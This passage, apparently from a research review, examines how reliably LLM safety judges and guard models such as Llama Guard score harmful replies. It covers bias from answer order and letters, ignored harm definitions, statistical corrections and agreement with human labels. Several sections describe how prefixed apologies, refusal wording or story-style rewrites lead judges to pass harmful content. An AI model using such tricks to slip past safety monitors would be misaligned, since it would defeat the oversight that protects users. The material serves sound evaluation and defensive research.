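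None of these experiments observed a safety judge's threshold. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) points out that a judge behind a commercial interface has no threshold that researchers can see or set. It recommends asking for a graded score and applying a fixed cut-off afterwards. Researchers could collect such scores under all twelve of Zhang's prompts. If the scores rose or fell together and the replies stayed in the same order, the threshold explanation would hold. If the order changed, the wording would be affecting what the judge counts as harm. Asking for a score also changes the instructions, so the result might not fully apply to yes-or-no verdicts.

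### When the definition of harm changes

Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* that giving judges a new definition of harm often doesn't change many more verdicts than a slight rewording does, although it should. They tested 13 judges, three of them guard models, mainly on requests that human annotators had sorted by topic and severity. The sorting let the researchers work out the correct label under any definition.

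Their basic policy covered five topics, including self-harm, sexual content and hate. It allowed neutral information and banned more serious content. They then wrote two alternatives. One allowed everything about self-harm and banned any sexual content. The other banned any mention of the five topics, so even a request for self-harm support resources became "unsafe".

More than 15% of the labels on 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese should have changed under the new definitions, but the judges changed about 5% on average. Removing the definition barely changed their accuracy under the basic policy. The judges seem to have been applying an idea of safety from their training, which happened to match that policy.

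The judges applied the new definitions better when the task didn't mention safety. Alloula and colleagues asked them to sort the same requests into "category 1" and "category 2", with the same boundaries. The number of changed labels more than doubled, though it still fell short of what the definitions required. This suggests that words such as "unsafe" carry a meaning from training that a written definition doesn't fully replace. The new prompt also spelled out what belonged in each category, which may have helped.

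In another test, the instructions defined only ball sports as unsafe. Most judges applied this rule almost without error to texts about sports and school subjects. Some did worse on texts that were harmful in the ordinary sense, for which the rule required the answer "safe". The Claude models and a small model called Tiny Aya got 15% to 45% of those wrong. Llama Guard also did poorly, although Meta had trained its first version to follow edited policies.

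These results seem to conflict with those of Weng and colleagues, whose judges readily followed a change from a strict policy to a lenient one. Part of the difference is that Weng and colleagues deliberately included many cases on which strict and lenient standards disagree, so there were more verdicts to change. Their two policies were also ordinary views of safety, whereas Alloula and colleagues' definitions required judges to ban harmless information or allow content that most developers train models to reject. Judges may follow instructions that fall within the range of policies used in their training, but not those outside it. Testing both kinds of change on the same judges and material would show whether this is true.

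Judges can therefore change their verdicts when the instructions are reworded with no change in meaning, yet give the same verdicts when the definition of safety changes substantially. A school that bans its chatbot from discussing alcohol, for example, can't assume that a judge will apply the ban just because it is in the prompt. The school would need to test the judge on harmless remarks about wine, which break its rule but are safe by the usual definition.

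## Experiments that change the order of the answer options

A judge's prompt usually lists the answers the judge may give. The order of the list carries no information about harm, yet reversing it can change the verdict. How this happens depends on what the judge has to output.

- **A letter.** A prompt might offer "(A) flag this content" and "(B) do not flag it". The judge may prefer an answer because of its place in the list, which is position bias, or because of the letter that names it, which is label bias.
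- **The safer of two replies.** The judge receives replies from two chatbots and picks one. If it leans towards whichever comes first, the order of the replies can decide which chatbot looks safer.
- **"Safe" or "unsafe".** Most guard models answer this way. The instruction names one of the two words first, so position bias is possible. A preference for the word "safe" is harder to isolate, because an experimenter can attach the letter A to either verdict but can't make "safe" mean harmful.

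The order of the material being judged can also affect a guard's verdict, and reordering the answer options wouldn't help with that. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) moved the decisive passage around within increasingly long harmless text, and several guards did much worse when the passage came early.

### One reply, two verdicts

The log-odds of a verdict are the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of the alternative. They are 0 when both verdicts are equally likely, and separate influences on the verdict add up. Suppose the content of a reply favours "unsafe" by 0.4, and being listed first adds 0.6 to either answer.

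| Place of "unsafe" | Log-odds of "unsafe" | Probability of "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0 | 0.73 |
| Second | 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 | 0.45 |
| Average of the two log-odds | 0.4 | 0.60 |

At a threshold of 0.5, swapping the options changes the verdict from "unsafe" to "safe". Averaging the log-odds over both orders cancels the bias, leaving the 0.60 that the content alone would give.

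The same bias would not change the verdict in a clear case. If the content favoured "unsafe" by 3, the probability would be 0.97 in one order and 0.92 in the other. The verdict would change only for replies with a content-based probability between about 0.35 and 0.65. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in general judging, where position bias is strongest when the two answers are close in quality.

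A position bias may barely affect the average score on an exam. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) found that some models avoided option D, but their scores stayed close to the average over all placements because the correct answers were spread fairly evenly over the letters. But if a safety test puts "unsafe" in the same place in every prompt, the bias pushes all the borderline verdicts in one direction and so changes the harmful-response rate.

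### Place or letter?

In the usual layout, option A comes first, so a preference for the letter A looks the same as a preference for the first position. Moving the correct answer around reveals a bias but not which kind it is. Swapping the letters, so that the first option is labelled B, can distinguish the two. Suppose a judge leans towards the first option by 0.6. After the swap, the lean stays at +0.6 if position causes it and becomes −0.6 if the letter does. Researchers can also remove the letters and ask for the text of the answer, which leaves only position bias.

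Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, used both methods on 20 models. They began by showing that the position of the correct answer had a large effect on scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam with four options per question. LLaMA 30B scored 53.1% on the original exam, 68.2% when every correct answer was A and 41.2% when every correct answer was D.

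To measure the bias, they calculated a model's accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer was A, B, C or D, and took the standard deviation of the four accuracies. An unbiased model would score close to 0. The table gives their results for GPT-3.5 on MMLU and on ARC, a set of school science questions.

| Version of the prompt | Bias, MMLU | Accuracy, MMLU (%) | Bias, ARC | Accuracy, ARC (%) |
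|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual letters | 5.5 | 67.2 | 3.3 | 84.3 |
| Letters shuffled | 5.1 | 63.9 | 3.7 | 80.3 |
| Letters removed | 1.0 | 66.7 | 0.6 | 84.9 |
| Warning about shuffled options | 6.1 | 66.3 | 3.9 | 84.2 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 4.5 | 66.8 | 3.4 | 84.5 |

After shuffling, each letter appears in every place, so position bias should no longer favour any letter. Shuffling hardly changed the bias, but removing the letters cut it by about four fifths. Zheng and colleagues concluded that label bias is the main cause and that position bias is weaker and irregular. Removing the letters also reduced the bias in most of the other models, but LLaMA 30B remained strongly biased, and two Llama 2 models became slightly more biased on MMLU and ARC.

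In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) dispute this reading. They shuffled the answers, keeping each with its letter, and measured the bias of 11 models before and after. The change in bias varied so much between models that they considered the test inconclusive about position bias.

They then replaced the letters with rare symbols, including a section sign and a Cyrillic letter, which have no familiar order. Most models became more biased, and all of them lost accuracy. Further shuffling of the symbols or the answers changed the bias unpredictably. Rare symbols should have reduced the bias if it came from the familiarity of "A" or "B", so the result shows that label bias isn't just a habit of choosing common letters. This doesn't refute Zheng and colleagues, since strange symbols may make a question harder and leave the model more dependent on whatever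 bias it has.

Removing the letters also creates a problem, because it changes how researchers read off the answer. For open models, Zheng and colleagues had to compare the probabilities of whole answers instead of single letters. Alzahrani and colleagues found that scoring the text of the answers reduced the bias even when the letters stayed in the prompt. The improvement may therefore depend on how the model has to answer as well as on whether it sees the letters.

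A third experiment, in *Unveiling Selection Biases* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2024), changed the answer options' letters and positions separately. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model's chosen answer changed in Winogrande, a commonsense test. Of the paper's six tests, Winogrande is the closest to a safety verdict because it has two options per question.

| Model | Letters exchanged, answers stay in place | Answers exchanged, letters move with them | Answers exchanged, letters stay in place |
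|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.3 | 96.6 | 100.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 88.7 | 3.8 | 99.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.3 | 20.1 | 100.0 |
| PaLM 2 | 23.9 | 10.3 | 34.6 |
| Gemini Pro | 15.1 | 45.6 | 61.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 22.1 | 29.8 | 40.5 |

The smallest Llama model nearly always chose the answer in the same position, whatever its letter. The two larger ones mostly chose the same letter, whatever its position. All three were below 50% accuracy, so the content of the answers had little influence on their choices. Across all six tests, the three commercial models were more sensitive to position than to letter in 17 of 18 cases, which seems to contradict Zheng and colleagues.

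The results conflict partly because the studies used different measures. Wei and colleagues counted every changed answer, including changes that cancel out across questions, while Zheng and colleagues measured only a consistent lean towards particular letters. The Winogrande results also show that the dominant bias can differ between models of one family on the same questions, so a laboratory would need to test its own judge to know which bias it has.

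### Position bias in current models

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, October 2026) tested eight models, from Qwen3-1.7B to GPT-5.2 and the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4. It placed every correct MMLU answer at A, then at B, then C, then D, and reported the gap between each model's best and worst accuracy.

When the models reasoned step by step before answering in English, the gap was 1.5 to 5.1 points. When they answered directly, it was 15.3 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 6.6 for Qwen3-8B, 12.1 for Qwen3-235B and 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4. Li and colleagues' conclusion that larger models are much less biased holds for the comparison with Qwen3-1.7B, but the direct answers show no steady improvement above that size. Step-by-step reasoning made a bigger difference than model size, although it had hardly helped GPT-3.5 in 2023. "Thinking" models, which write long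 reasoning before they answer, were almost free of the bias.

The gaps were often wider in languages other than English. GPT-5.2's gap was 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese, and Qwen3-32B's was 2.9 in English and 29.5 in Arabic, even with step-by-step reasoning.

The direct answers are probably the better comparison for guards, because a guard such as Llama Guard gives its verdict in the first word. But the exam questions have four options and no safety content. The letter and position of an answer also always changed together, so the results don't show whether the letter or the position causes the remaining bias.

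### Judges that pick the safer reply

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) provide direct evidence on safety in *Safer or Luckier?*. They gave 11 judges 2,303 pairs of chatbot replies to prompts about misinformation, child sexual abuse material, self-harm, toxicity and sexual content. For each pair, the judge had to pick the safer reply or call a tie.

In one test, the two replies were identical, so the only correct answer was a tie. In the other, the replies came from different chatbots, and Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant measured how much a chatbot's win rate changed when its replies switched position. In the table, a positive figure means the judge favoured the first reply, and a negative figure means it favoured the second.

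| Judge | Identical replies (net preference, %) | Different replies (change in win rate, points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 9 | 18 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64 | 4 |
| Command R Plus | 0 | 13 |
| Command R | −36 | 0 |
| Mistral Large | 0 | −12 |
| Mistral 8x7B | 1 | −1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | −1 | −16 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −11 | −29 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5 | −4 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | −15 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1 | −23 |

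Most judges recognised identical replies as a tie, but seven of the 11 shifted a chatbot's win rate by 12 points or more when the replies differed. Repeating the test on the same input changed win rates by less than 1 point, so run-to-run variation doesn't explain the shifts. A check with identical replies would have missed most of this bias, including all of GPT-4o's.

Verdicts that change in opposite directions cancel out in a win rate, so a judge with a small figure in the last column may still be affected by order. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), which compared general answers, Llama 3 8B gave inconsistent verdicts on 76.2% of pairs when the order was reversed, compared with 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Llama 3 8B's win rates in the safety test shifted by only 4 points, but the share of individual verdicts that changed could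 have been much larger.

The direction of a bias may not carry over from general judging to safety either. GPT-4o mini favoured the second reply in the safety test, but when Yagubyan asked it to pick the better of two general answers, it chose the first in 21 of 29 comparisons. The two studies also used different prompts and answers, so the subject alone may not explain the reversal.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's judges all date from 2024 or earlier. In a newer test without safety content, Feng and colleagues estimated that option order was the largest source of inconsistent verdicts for Gemma 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5. For Qwen3.6 and gpt-oss, most of the inconsistency was random, so reversing the order would matter less than repeating the call.

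### Exchanging "flag" and "do not flag"

Most safety tests score one reply at a time, so the order of the verdict options matters more than the order of the replies. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) gave general models about 200 items from each of seven safety datasets and two options, with "(A)" always meaning flag and "(B)" do not flag. Llama 3.1 8B appeared far too strict, flagging 85% of the harmless items and missing 8% of the harmful ones. OLMo 2 7B appeared far too lenient, flagging 10% of the harmless items and missing 54% of the harmful ones.

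Some of that apparent strictness came from the order of the options. When Hu swapped them, Llama's false-positive rate on XSTest's 100 harmless but dangerous-sounding requests fell from 97% to 33%. On a dataset of everyday moral judgements, the swap reversed whether false alarms or misses were more common for Gemma 2 9B. An operator who had tried only the original order could have rejected Llama as too strict. But the fall in false alarms doesn't by itself show that Llama judged better after the swap, because it may only have become more lenient.

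Other developers had trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B to reason before answering. With the original layout, this version flagged 17% of harmless items and missed 21% of harmful ones. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that reasoning reduces the bias, although the extra training may have changed the model's judgement in other ways.

Swapping the answer options does not always change a system's output much. *SPOT* (2026) describes a safety system for image generators that asks a language model, and then a model that can interpret images, to choose between A for safe and B for unsafe. Swapping the meanings of A and B in both steps left the safety and quality of the images nearly unchanged. The test measured the whole system's output, so some individual verdicts could still have changed.

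Nobody seems to have published the corresponding test for a guard that answers in words, with the order of "safe" and "unsafe" swapped in the instruction and everything else unchanged. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists position bias among the four judge biases that matter most for safety evaluation, but the evidence it cites comes from general comparisons of two answers. The results from exams and general judging plausibly apply to Llama Guard's verdicts, but this is unproved. Meta trained Llama Guard to answer in one fixed format, which could have removed the bias or created one.

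### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to run the judge in both orders and average the log-odds, as in the worked example. Wei and colleagues multiplied the two probabilities, which leads to the same choice. This raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by 1.2 to 4.6 points across their six tests. With more than two options, researchers can try every order or only the rotations (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC). Rotation puts each answer under each letter once, which is enough to cancel a constant preference for a letter or position.

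Zheng and colleagues' method, PriDe, is cheaper. It assumes that the probability a model gives to a letter is proportional to

(preference for the letter) × (belief in the answer under that letter).

In the worked example, the log-odds of A are 1.0 when A means "unsafe" and 0.2 when A means "safe". The content adds 0.4 in the first case and subtracts 0.4 in the second, so the average, 0.6, is the preference for A regardless of content. This includes any preference for the first place, since A always stands there, so PriDe doesn't need to separate the two biases. The researcher estimates the preference on a small sample, runs the remaining items in one order and removes it from their scores. If a new reply has log-odds of 0.9 for "unsafe" at A, subtracting 0.6 leaves 0.3, a probability of 0.57.

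The table gives the number of judge calls needed for 10,000 replies, if PriDe uses a 5% sample.

| Method | Two options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One order, no correction | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Every rotation | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Every order | 20,000 | 240,000 |
| PriDe | 10,500 | 11,500 |

PriDe depends on the preference being about the same for every item. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, an estimate from one school subject worked reasonably well on others, though accuracy fell slightly when the subjects were very different. They advise re-estimating the preference when the material changes. It is an open question whether an estimate from requests about weapons would work for replies about self-harm.

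Both PriDe and averaging the log-odds need the judge's probabilities, which many commercial services don't reveal. Zheng and colleagues approximated GPT-3.5's probabilities by sampling 100 answers per question, which uses up most of the savings. Averaging the verdicts alone is a poor substitute because it can produce ties. At temperature 0, the judge in the worked example answers "unsafe" in one order and "safe" in the other, so the vote is tied even though the content favours "unsafe". Feng and colleagues found that such ties became more common when they lowered the temperature of a Qwen judge. Counting ties as abstentions instead of breaking them by coin toss changed the estimated effect of the lower temperature on accuracy by almost 10 points.

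PriDe can't correct a preference for the word "safe" itself, because "safe" can't be reassigned to a different answer the way an option letter can. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tried a related method called contextual calibration. They gave a guard an input without content, such as a single space, recorded the probabilities of its two verdicts, and divided the probabilities of its later verdicts by those values. This made the guards' confidence more accurate for user messages, but a different method worked better for replies. *UniGuard* (2026) applies the same correction to newer guards. The correction treats a preference for "safe" on a blank message as bias, which is debatable because a blank message is harmless and "safe" is the right answer. With two verdicts, the correction adds the same amount to every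 item's log-odds, so its effect on verdicts is the same as moving the threshold.

### When the judge is wrong in both orders

Averaging removes the influence of order but doesn't change how the judge assesses the content. Suppose a reply is harmful but its content favours "safe" by 1.0. With the same position bias of 0.6, the probability of "unsafe" is 0.40 in one order and 0.17 in the other, and averaging gives 0.27. The judge's verdicts are consistent, but it wrongly passes the reply in all three cases.

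Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found a systematic error of this kind. They copied a reply and began the copy with an apology and a statement that the chatbot could not respond. In their published example, the apology precedes a list of tweets claiming that chemtrails are real. They then asked each judge to compare the two versions in both orders and averaged the results. The harmful text was the same in both versions, so the right answer was again a tie.

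GPT-4 Turbo preferred the copy with an apology by a net 97%, GPT-4o by 83% and GPT-4o mini by 76%. Command R preferred the copy without one by 49%, and only Command R Plus was close to neutral. Chatbots often apologise when they refuse, so the judges had probably learned to treat an apology as a sign of safety. The effect was smaller when the replies came from different chatbots, but adding apologies to one chatbot's replies still raised its win rate by 10 to 15 points with five of the 11 judges.

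Combining judges with different biases helped more than averaging over orders could. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant took the majority verdict of three models: Llama 3 70B, which favours the first reply; Claude 3 Sonnet, which favours the second to a similar degree; and Command R Plus, chosen for its resistance to apologies. Apologies and order still influenced this jury, but much less than they influenced most single judges. The jury required three calls per comparison.

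The apology effect also occurs when a guard scores single replies. In *Style Over Substance* (2026), putting a refusal in front of otherwise unchanged replies switched 23 of Llama Guard 4's verdicts from "unsafe" to "safe" and none the other way. Presenting the replies as educational switched 34 to "safe" and one to "unsafe". Adding a moralising ending switched 16 to "unsafe" and none to "safe".

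## Judges checked against human labels

Human labels provide an independent standard for checking judges. Comparing two judges with each other doesn't show which is right when they disagree, and both can be wrong even when they agree. With enough human labels, researchers can estimate a judge's true-positive rate (TPR) and false-positive rate (FPR), which determine how far a measured harmful-response rate is from the true one.

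### From the judge's errors to the measured rate

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, ask when one attack success rate is comparable with another. Suppose a share α of a chatbot's replies is harmful. The judge flags a share TPR of those replies and a share FPR of the remaining 1 − α, so the measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

For the judge in the first worked example (TPR 69%, FPR 11%, true rate 10%), this gives 16.8%, the same as counting the flags.

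If the judge has the same two error rates for chatbots A and B, most of the formula cancels when we subtract one measured rate from the other:

measured A − measured B = (TPR − FPR) × (true A − true B).

For this judge, TPR − FPR is 0.58, so a true difference of 10 percentage points shrinks to 5.8. The chatbots stay in the same order as long as the judge flags harmful replies more often than harmless ones, but random variation can more easily hide the smaller difference.

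The order is not safe if the error rates differ between the chatbots. Here are two models that are equally harmful:

| | True rate | TPR | FPR | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 90% | 5% | 22% |
| Model B | 20% | 70% | 15% | 26% |

Model B looks worse only because the judge makes different mistakes on its replies. If B's true rate were 15%, it would be the safer model, but its measured rate would still be 23.3%. It would look safer than A only if its true rate were below about 12.7%. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that the same can happen with attacks, where the less successful of two can get the higher measured rate.

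A judge can be equally accurate on two equally harmful systems and still report different rates of harm for them. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, half of each system's replies are harmful, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from both. It reports a rate of 46% for the first system and 60% for the second. Those figures imply a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% for the first system, and 90% and 30% for the second. The judge's mistakes are mostly missed harm on the first system and mostly false alarms on the second.

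A judge is therefore a confound in a comparison when its TPR or FPR differs between the things compared. For two models with the same true rate α, the false difference is

(TPR of A − TPR of B) × α + (FPR of A − FPR of B) × (1 − α).

In the table, the first term is +4 points and the second is −8, so they sum to −4. The two terms can cancel, but only by coincidence. At a true rate of 20%, a one-point difference in FPR matters four times as much as a one-point difference in TPR, because there are four times as many harmless replies. A judge that is equally poor for every model distorts the rates but not their order, so a poor judge is not necessarily a confound by this definition. A good judge can still be one if the models are close together and its few errors fall mostly on one of them.

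Chouldechova and colleagues collected signs that this happens in practice. The developers of one attack noticed that their judges often labeled Claude 2.1's safe replies as harmful because they were worded unusually, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Another team's judge flagged replies that contained only a special marker. Attacks that add nonsense strings to a request may also produce confused replies that judges wrongly flag, which would make those attacks look more successful than they are.

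### Correcting the measured rate

Solving the formula for α gives a correction:

true rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Statisticians call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model judges. The estimator gives (0.22 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 20% for model A and (0.26 − 0.15) / 0.55 = 20% for model B.

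This correction works only because each model has its own error rates. Researchers often have only one pair of rates for the judge. If they used the averages here (a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10%), the corrected rates would be 17.1% for A and 22.9% for B, and the false difference would grow from 4 points to almost 6. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) treats reusing one set of labels across models as an assumption that the judge's errors stay the same.

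The correction is also unstable when TPR and FPR are close, because it divides by the difference between them. If the difference is 0.1, a one-point error in the measured rate becomes a ten-point error in the corrected one. If the two rates are equal, the verdicts carry no information about harm and the correction is undefined.

Too few labels cause a similar problem. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, estimated one of its judge's error rates from only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected results came out below zero. Without any human labels, even a measured fault rate of 0% is ambiguous, because the judge may be unable to detect the fault, as *Catching One in Five* (2026) notes about judges of customer-service style agents.

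*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models with 264 harmful requests, first unchanged and then as jailbreaks. Its judge, a group of language models, flagged 11.08% of replies as unsafe without attacks and 18.65% with them. Compared with human labels, the judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. These error rates can't hold for the benchmark's replies as a whole, because a judge with those rates would have flagged at least 37.9% of them.

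These numbers can't all apply to the same replies. A judge that flags 37.9% of safe replies, and a larger share of unsafe ones, would flag at least 37.9% of any collection. The correction gives true rates of about −59% and −42%, which are impossible. The judge's FPR must be much lower on the benchmark's replies than on the labelled ones, perhaps because the benchmark contains more plain refusals, which are easy to recognise.

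The error is easy to miss if we correct only the difference between the two conditions. Dividing the 7.57-point increase by 0.457 gives 16.6 points, which looks plausible but uses the same unsuitable error rates. Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues list judge errors and real robustness among the possible reasons.

Some researchers use a simpler correction, multiplying the measured rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) recommends this for judges that flag too much. The result is TPR × α, the share of replies that are both harmful and flagged, so it leaves out harmful replies the judge missed.

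In Gao's data, humans labelled about 45% of 596 replies as harmful. A classifier from HarmBench caught 97.4% of the harmful replies, so leaving missed ones out of the correction hardly matters. Qwen2.5 7B, a general model, caught only 17.4%. Despite its high precision of 94%, its corrected rate would be about 8%, compared with the 45% that humans found. Gao acknowledges that the method can't repair this kind of error.

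### A Coin Flip for Safety

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) concludes that safety judges do only slightly better than a coin toss when they score replies to attacks.

The researchers sent 100 HarmBench requests to four open models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters, both directly and through four published attacks. An automated judge, StrongREJECT, screened the replies. People then labelled 6,642 of those it flagged, on a scale from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 and above counting as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 themselves and hired annotators for the rest. When they checked 90 of the hired annotators' assignments, they agreed with 95% of the labels.

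For the main test, they selected 2,746 replies, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each combination of model and attack. Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard, JailJudge and the HarmBench classifier then scored them. The four judges' overall accuracy was between about 50% and 60%, where guessing gives 50%. Changing the threshold wouldn't have helped much. On replies from Llama 3.1 8B, JailJudge's ROC-AUC was between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack.

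This is the judges' accuracy only on replies that StrongREJECT had already flagged, so a judge had already misclassified every harmless reply in the sample. The sample therefore contained few plain refusals, which judges usually classify correctly.

The judge in the first worked example labelled 87% of 1,000 replies correctly and flagged 168 of them. Researchers could keep only the flagged replies, balance the two classes and test a second judge on that sample. If the second judge made exactly the same mistakes as the first, it would flag everything in the sample and score 50%, although it would be correct on 87% of the original 1,000. If it had the same error rates but made its mistakes independently, it would score 79%.

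The low scores therefore suggest that the four judges share many of StrongREJECT's errors, or that these replies are hard for any judge. They don't support the claim that judges are close to guessing in safety tests as a whole. The HarmBench classifier did much better on other samples. It labelled 90% of Gao's replies correctly, although those came from the set that HarmBench's developers built to validate it. In Schwinn and colleagues' sample, its accuracy fell to 45% on Llama 3.1 8B's replies to direct requests.

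The evidence of shared errors is useful in itself, because researchers often take agreement among judges as reassurance. Schwinn and colleagues measured agreement with

1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

and p is the share of judges that call a reply harmful. The score is 1 if all four judges agree, 0 if they split evenly and about 0.19 if one dissents. On several of the 100 requests, the judges were almost unanimous but mostly wrong. When three of them misjudged a reply, the fourth usually did too. Averaging their scores didn't produce a clear match with the human ratings either, so adding judges of the same kind is not a reliable remedy.

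The study has stronger evidence on precision, which can be estimated by labelling only the flagged replies. An attack called Best-of-N sends up to 10,000 variations of a request and usually counts as successful if the judge flags any of the replies. False alarms therefore add up, as they do under the any-turn rule. With an FPR of 0.1% and independent errors, 1,000 harmless replies would produce at least one flag 63% of the time. On the smallest model, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before Schwinn and colleagues corrected for precision and the lowest afterwards.

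They attribute this partly to attacks that exploit the judge's weaknesses. But low precision doesn't by itself show that an attack's replies are harder to judge, because precision also depends on the share of replies that are harmful. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, precision is 82% when 20% of replies are harmful and 15% when 1% are. Best-of-N produces huge numbers of mostly harmless replies, so the judge's precision there would be low even if its error rates were the same for every attack. The study would need labels on replies that StrongREJECT passed to tell the two explanations apart or to measure how much harm StrongREJECT missed.

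Some of the published numbers conflict:

- The paper gives the number of labels as both 6,442 and 6,642. The second is probably right, because it is the sum of the two groups of labels.
- It describes 1,437 replies as harmful, "78%", and 5,205 as harmless, "22%". The percentages are evidently the wrong way round. The rest of the description fits the counts, since ratings become rarer from 1 to 5. If so, only 22% of StrongREJECT's flags were correct.
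- The judges' average accuracy before the researchers removed difficult requests is 57% in the text and 53% in a caption.

Schwinn and colleagues tested one proposed remedy, keeping only the 41 requests that the judges handled best, and average accuracy rose to 70%. Some of that gain was inevitable, because they chose the requests by the judges' accuracy in the same data.

All four judges were specialised open models, not frontier models such as the latest from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the study doesn't show whether larger judges would have avoided these errors.

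### The same content in a different style

Researchers can test whether something other than harm affects a judge's errors by changing it while keeping the harm the same. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested the style of replies this way. They had a language model rewrite each of 100 labelled replies from JailbreakBench, half of them harmful, as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. New human labels matched the originals on at least 99% of the rewritten replies, so the rewriting had preserved the harm.

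The story style had the largest effect. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies each judge missed and the percentage of harmless replies it flagged.

| Judge | Missed, original | Missed, story | False alarms, original | False alarms, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12 | 36 | 22 | 14 |
| ShieldGemma | 50 | 70 | 10 | 4 |
| WildGuard | 2 | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4 | 2 | 12 | 18 |

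The HarmBench classifier's misses rose by 24 points and its false alarms fell, so it became more lenient. It also became worse at telling harmful replies from harmless ones, with its d′ falling from about 1.95 to 1.44. The news style raised its misses by 12 points, while bulleted lists slightly improved the accuracy of all four judges.

Suppose two chatbots give harmful replies 20% of the time, but one answers plainly and the other tells stories. With these error rates, the HarmBench classifier would measure 35.2% for the plain chatbot and 24.0% for the storyteller, while Llama Guard 3 would measure 28.8% and 34.0%. Each judge would make a different chatbot look safer, although the two are equally harmful. Attacks that ask for fiction could distort a comparison in the same way, and so could apologies, which made many of the judges that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested more likely to rate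 a reply as safe.

With only 50 harmful replies, each one is worth 2 points, so the rise of 24 points comes from 12 replies. The smaller changes in the table, such as Llama Guard's 2 points, could easily be due to chance.

### Newer judges

Most human-label tests of frontier judges from 2026 are small checks at the end of papers on other subjects. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with one annotator on 95% of 100 replies and with the other on 96%, almost as often as the annotators agreed with each other (97%). But the judge was given a summary of the expected unsafe answer and only had to decide whether the reply matched it, which is easier than recognising harm without help.

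*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge whether replies gave useful help with harmful requests. On 185 replies in English, Chinese and a mixture of the two, the model's verdicts matched one annotator's with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86. Zhang ran the same judge under twelve prompts without human labels. The high agreement here came from a different prompt, so it doesn't show which of those twelve was most accurate.

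In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 agreed with human labels less often than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Two of the paper's authors labelled 200 replies without knowing which model had written them or what the judge had decided. GPT-4o mini agreed with their labels on 93% of the replies, Haiku 4.5 on 91%, Llama Guard 2 on 84.5% and Sonnet 5 on 82%. All four used the instructions from the main experiments, where GPT-4o mini was the judge. Only for GPT-4o mini does the paper report whether the errors were safe replies judged harmful or harmful replies judged safe, so Sonnet 5 may have applied a different standard of harm rather than overlooked anything.

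The authors compared GPT-4o mini's verdicts with human labels on 100 replies it had called unsafe and 100 it had called safe. It made 14 errors, 13 of which were harmful replies it had called safe. The authors conclude that the harmful-response rates in their paper are mild underestimates, but the error could be larger. If 13% of the replies judged safe were also harmful for a chatbot with a measured rate of 10%, its true rate would be about 22%, because the 13% would apply to the 90% of its replies judged safe. The share is probably lower for safer models, however, because the sample included replies from models without safety training.

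Judges also differ in the kind of error they make most often. *UDHRBench* (2026) found that, on items about human rights, Grok, Gemini and the Arabic-language model Fanar missed violations more often than they raised false alarms, while ChatGPT did the opposite. Fanar missed 14 to 20 violations for every false alarm. Adding a few worked examples to its instructions reduced this to about five, which again suggests that instructions change a judge's strictness.

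*AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 judges on conversations with AI companions and measured how often they flagged chats that the benchmark labels harmless. GPT-5.4 flagged 26% of these chats, Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 23%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 9% and Mistral Medium 3 flagged 90%. At that rate, a companion that never did any harm would have a measured harm rate of 26% with GPT-5.4 as the judge.

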